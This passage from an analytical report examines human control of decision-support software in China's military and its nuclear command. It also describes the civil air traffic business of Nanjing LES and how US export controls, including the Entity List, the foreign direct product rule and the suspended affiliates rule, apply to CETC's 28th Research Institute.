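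Kania finds that the PLA has been fairly pragmatic about human control. Its strategists have looked for the most effective mix of human and machine and have not treated traditional human control as an absolute requirement. But they have kept a role for humans. In 2016 Liu Guozhi, then director of the Central Military Commission's science and technology arm, predicted that combined human and machine intelligence would become the highest form of intelligence.

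A commander can also keep formal authority but lose most of the actual control over a decision, for example when an officer has thirty seconds to approve a plan and no way to check it. The "five incapables" make this worse, because an officer who cannot judge a situation needs the software most and is least able to notice when it is wrong.

Official statements cannot establish how much commanders really decide. Exercise records could, if they showed how often commanders changed or rejected the software's advice and how long they took. It would also help to know what happens to an officer who overrules the system and turns out to be wrong. If overruling it wrongly ends careers but following bad advice does not, most officers will follow the advice.

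### Nuclear command

Decision-support software could affect nuclear command without recommending a launch, for example by detecting an incoming missile, assessing whether an attack is real or listing possible responses. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement concerns that final decision and does not rule out using software in the steps before it.

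Little public evidence shows how far China has gone in those earlier steps. The PLA began command automation in its missile force in the 1970s, but that is not much evidence about AI today. The Rocket Force, which now operates both nuclear and conventional missiles, placed only four of the 343 public AI contracts that Fedasiuk and colleagues found. Any nuclear project would very probably be secret, so the low number is weak evidence that such work is rare.

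Bresnick cites two 2022 papers in which Chinese experts warn that AI is hard to explain and would be risky in nuclear command or early warning. One of them, by Chen Xinzhong, Cao Gang and Guo Xiaohong, appeared in the institute's journal. It is the only link between the institute and nuclear command in Bresnick's or Kania's work. The link is weak because the paper concerns American and Russian weapons, the journal often publishes outsiders, and Bresnick does not say where the three authors work.

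The institute's conventional systems could still indirectly affect the risk of nuclear escalation. Some Chinese scholars fear that an enemy might use cyberattacks or autonomous weapons against nuclear command. If China's nuclear and conventional forces share sensors or networks, an attack meant to blind a conventional headquarters could look like the start of a nuclear strike. The risk would then depend on how the networks are connected, even if the institute had never worked on a nuclear system.

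A Rocket Force contract with the institute for warning or launch-control software would show a direct tie, but proving that no tie exists would be much harder. China could reduce the uncertainty by stating which nuclear functions it keeps free of AI, though outsiders would struggle to verify this. Bresnick recommends that the United States and China discuss limits on AI in nuclear command and standards for testing military AI, but expects binding agreements to be difficult. The two governments' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, exposed tensions between them.

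## US export controls and the civil air traffic business

The 28th Research Institute was selling civil systems long before the United States restricted it. In its 1996 brochure, it offered an air traffic control system with a range of 512 kilometres that could process 2,000 to 3,000 flight plans and warn controllers of conflicts between aircraft. Other systems managed ship traffic in ports, collected highway tolls and kept track of oilfield supplies. The institute's traffic lights in central Nanjing adjusted to a mixture of cars and bicycles. It marketed some equipment for both civil and military use, including a display console for airport towers, radar stations and "military command centers at all levels".

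### Nanjing LES today

The most visible part of the civil business is now Nanjing LES Information Technology (莱斯信息), which CETC controls through the LES group company. Nanjing LES listed on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, in June 2023, six months after the United States put it on the Entity List. The US action therefore did not keep it from raising money in China.

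Nanjing LES reported revenue of 1.274 billion yuan for 2025, down 21% from 2024, and a net profit of 55 million yuan, down 57%.

| Business | 2025 revenue (million yuan) | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic management | 645.6 | +3% |
| City management | 309.6 | +15% |
| Road traffic | 261.1 | −61% |
| Business software and other | 54.1 | +37% |

Nanjing LES's main air traffic product shows controllers where each flight is and predicts possible conflicts. Another product forecasts how many flights each airport and block of airspace will have to handle, so that officials can hold departures before a block fills up. The company built China's national flow management system and the control system at Beijing's Daxing airport. The software does much the same data merging and forecasting that a military headquarters needs, but the aircraft normally cooperate and nobody is trying to deceive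 it. The company also sells platforms for approving and monitoring drone flights, which it says more than ten major cities use.

The road business sells traffic signals and the software that coordinates them. City management includes command centres for local governments and databases that record the creditworthiness of companies and individuals. It also includes defence mobilisation, the work of calling up civilian people, vehicles and factories for war. Nanjing LES took on its first command software project in this field in 1998. In 2025 it spent 7.2 million yuan on a version that uses large language models, and planned to promote it to five provincial customers in 2026. The company calls itself a supplier of civil command information systems, but claims a strong position on both the military and civil sides of the mobilisation market.

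### The December 2022 rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs most US export controls, added 36 organisations to the Entity List with effect from 16 December 2022. Its *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) gives the same reason for listing 21 of them, that they had acquired or tried to acquire US-origin items to support China's military modernisation. Those 21 include the institute, four LES companies, a laboratory and ten companies carrying the name of the chip designer Cambricon.

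A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, makes these decisions. It can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The legal standard is "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts. The bureau did not publish those facts, so outsiders do not know what the institute bought or tried to buy.

Anyone who wants to send the institute an item covered by US export rules now needs a licence. This applies to ordinary American office printers as well as advanced processors, and to resale from a third country or within China. Officials review applications under a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. CETC's 13th institute, which works on semiconductors, faces stricter terms because the bureau found that it had supplied Russia's military or defence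 industry. Applications to supply it fall under a policy of denial, except those for ordinary food and medicine, which officials consider case by case.

The institute's entry also carries footnote 4, which applies the foreign direct product rule. This rule extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

### One chip under the foreign direct product rule

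Suppose a South Korean factory makes a graphics chip to a European design, with no American parts. A foreign product normally comes under US rules only if enough of its value, usually 25% for sales to China, is controlled American content. By this test, the chip would not be covered.

The footnote adds a different test with two parts. The first is met if an essential machine on the chip's production line, such as an American etching machine, came from certain kinds of US technology. The second is met if the institute is the buyer, a middleman or the final user, or if the chipmaker knows that the chip will go into something the institute has ordered, such as a display console that another company is assembling.

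If the chip meets both parts, the South Korean factory needs a licence from Washington and should expect a refusal. The bureau listed Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment in the same notice but without the footnote, so the factory could have sold that company the same chip without a licence unless some other control applied.

The rule is broad, but it depends on what the seller knows. A factory that sells ten thousand chips to a distributor may not know that fifty of them will end up in a command vehicle. A compliance clerk who searches only for "LES" could also miss the bureau's other names for the LES companies, which include "Rice Electronics" and "Electric Coles", apparently from rough translations of their Chinese names.

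### What the notice establishes about the institute

The bureau describes all 21 organisations as major AI chip research, manufacturing and sales entities. This fits Cambricon but not what is publicly known of the institute's products. The bureau also says the organisations are, or have close ties to, government bodies that support the Chinese military, which describes the institute much better. Officials probably wrote one justification for a mixed group. Cambricon's chips could also have gone into the institute's systems, but the bureau did not describe such a link. The notice is therefore weak evidence that the institute makes AI chips.

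The addresses are more informative. The institute and Nanjing LES Electronic Equipment share the address 99 Houbiaoying Road in Nanjing. The LES group company is at 1 Alfalfa Garden East Street, and the institute has another address at 1-2 on the same street. One address for Nanjing LES Information Technology is 1 Muxu Yuan Street, which is probably the same place as the group company's, because *muxu yuan* is Chinese for "alfalfa garden". Its main address, 8 Yongzhi Road, is also an address for LES Electronic Equipment. The fourth company, a cybersecurity firm, shares a building with LES Electronic Equipment. A fifth company, in the nearby city of Liyang, shares no address with the institute but has "28th Research Institute" in its name. Shared premises do not prove ownership, but together with the names they make a close connection to the institute very likely.

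The bureau lists the Key Laboratory of Information Systems Engineering at a building of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, an address that does not indicate that the laboratory is part of the institute. A laboratory with almost the same name published the paper on command agents in the institute's journal, so the two organisations may well know each other's work.

### Other government lists

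Other lists name the institute's parent group, CETC, and have smaller direct effects on the institute. The Pentagon included CETC in its June 2021 list of Chinese military companies. Since 30 June 2026, a later law has barred the Pentagon from signing contracts with listed companies or firms they control. From June 2027, it will also bar the Pentagon from buying their products through other companies. The institute supplies command software to the PLA, so it was unlikely to win Pentagon contracts anyway.

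The US investment ban in Executive Order 14032 of June 2021 also names CETC. It forbids Americans to trade the publicly traded securities of the companies it names, but CETC's own shares are not publicly traded. Shares in its subsidiary Nanjing LES are, but the order's original list does not include that company, and the Treasury does not automatically extend the ban to subsidiaries.

Taiwan's list may matter more, because Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips and its exporters need a permit to send strategic high-tech goods to organisations on the list. Taiwan very probably copied its entry for the institute from the US one, since OpenSanctions records it with the same aliases and addresses, including a stray full stop after "NIEE".

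### The suspended ownership rule

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule extending its restrictions to any unlisted company that listed parties, separately or together, own by 50% or more, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). Six weeks later Washington suspended the rule for a year. In exchange, China suspended its new controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

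The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China extended a suspension of its own on the same day that Washington published the extension. In April 2025, it had barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses, to 16 American entities. It later suspended that ban and has now extended the suspension by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

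The suspension matters for the subsidiaries of the institute and of the LES companies that the bureau listed by name, but it does not change the position of the parent organisations themselves. Nanjing LES wholly owns LES Panding (莱斯磐鼎), which the 2022 notice does not mention. While the suspension lasts, an American supplier can sell Panding an ordinary computer without an Entity List licence, provided that no listed company is a party to the deal. If the rule returns in January, the same sale will need a licence. Without the rule, a listed company could have a reason to buy through its subsidiaries, and the bureau presumably wrote the rule to prevent this.

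### The arguments for and against

Under Secretary Alan Estevez said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) that the listings would restrict China's ability to use AI and other commercially available technology for military modernisation. Applied to the institute, the argument is that a display or processor sold for a control tower would work equally well in a command vehicle, and that the exporter cannot see where it goes after delivery.

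There is good evidence that civil and military work share technology. The 1990s console was for both markets, and Nanjing LES still designs its civil products around the OODA loop. The company also says its mobilisation business has military customers. The evidence for shared staff is weaker, and consists mainly of shared addresses and Zhou Fei's posts in both the group company and the listed one. Nanjing LES says its research operation is independent and has 316 research staff.

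China objects to the controls as a whole. Three days before the bureau announced the listings, it filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization against the US chip controls of October 2022, calling them protectionism in the name of national security. The complaint did not concern the institute.

A narrower objection is that the listing covers too much. Half of Nanjing LES's revenue comes from air traffic management, and blocking sales of screens for control towers does little to weaken the PLA. It could also make flying slightly less safe, including for foreign passengers. The US government could address this by reviewing flight-safety equipment case by case, as it does with food and medicine for the 13th institute, but it would have to check where the equipment went. American officials can do this in China when Beijing cooperates, and in the same announcement the bureau removed 25 Chinese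 parties from a separate watch list after successful checks. Inspecting a developer of PLA command systems would be much harder.

### Whether the controls bind

Nanjing LES tells investors that the US export control listing will not seriously harm its sales. It does expect some limits on buying foreign-brand parts, such as printers and display screens, for research and projects, and it warns of possible harm to academic exchanges and overseas business. Foreign revenue rose 69% in 2025, and the company won its first air traffic contract in Latin America, in Nicaragua. But foreign sales were only 22 million yuan, less than 2% of the total, so the growth is weak evidence of what the company might have sold without the listing.

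The accounts give some support to the company's view. The company attributes the fall in 2025 revenue mainly to road traffic, where local governments were spending less. In air traffic, its most technically demanding business, sales rose and the gross margin increased slightly to 37.4%. That margin would probably have fallen if replacing foreign parts had been very expensive.

Nanjing LES has spent 54 million yuan developing a version of its air traffic control system meant to run entirely on Chinese hardware and software, which is now finished. It spent 17.7 million yuan of that in 2025, about 11% of its research spending that year. The company says that substitutes take time to test and that customers may not accept them. It has also adapted its software to ARM-based processors, which are now used in Shanghai's air traffic system. ARM is a British design, so "domestic" may here mean a Chinese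 chip based on a foreign architecture.

China's aviation authorities wanted domestic equipment even without the controls, so the listing probably sped up a change that was already under way. Nanjing LES puts the domestic share of major new air traffic equipment at 96% by the end of 2025.

These figures cover a civil company with modest computing needs. Controls on advanced chips would matter much more to the institute's work on language models, but the institute has published no comparable figures for its own purchases. Researchers can also use American technology without importing hardware. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers were using US AI models. Export rules generally do not cover models that their developers have published for anyone to download, and an Entity List entry does little to stop researchers from using them.

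Renting computing power abroad is another way around the controls. A new rule is meant to close this route, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The firm expects major effects on many industries. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, so it is too early to know whether it will affect the institute.
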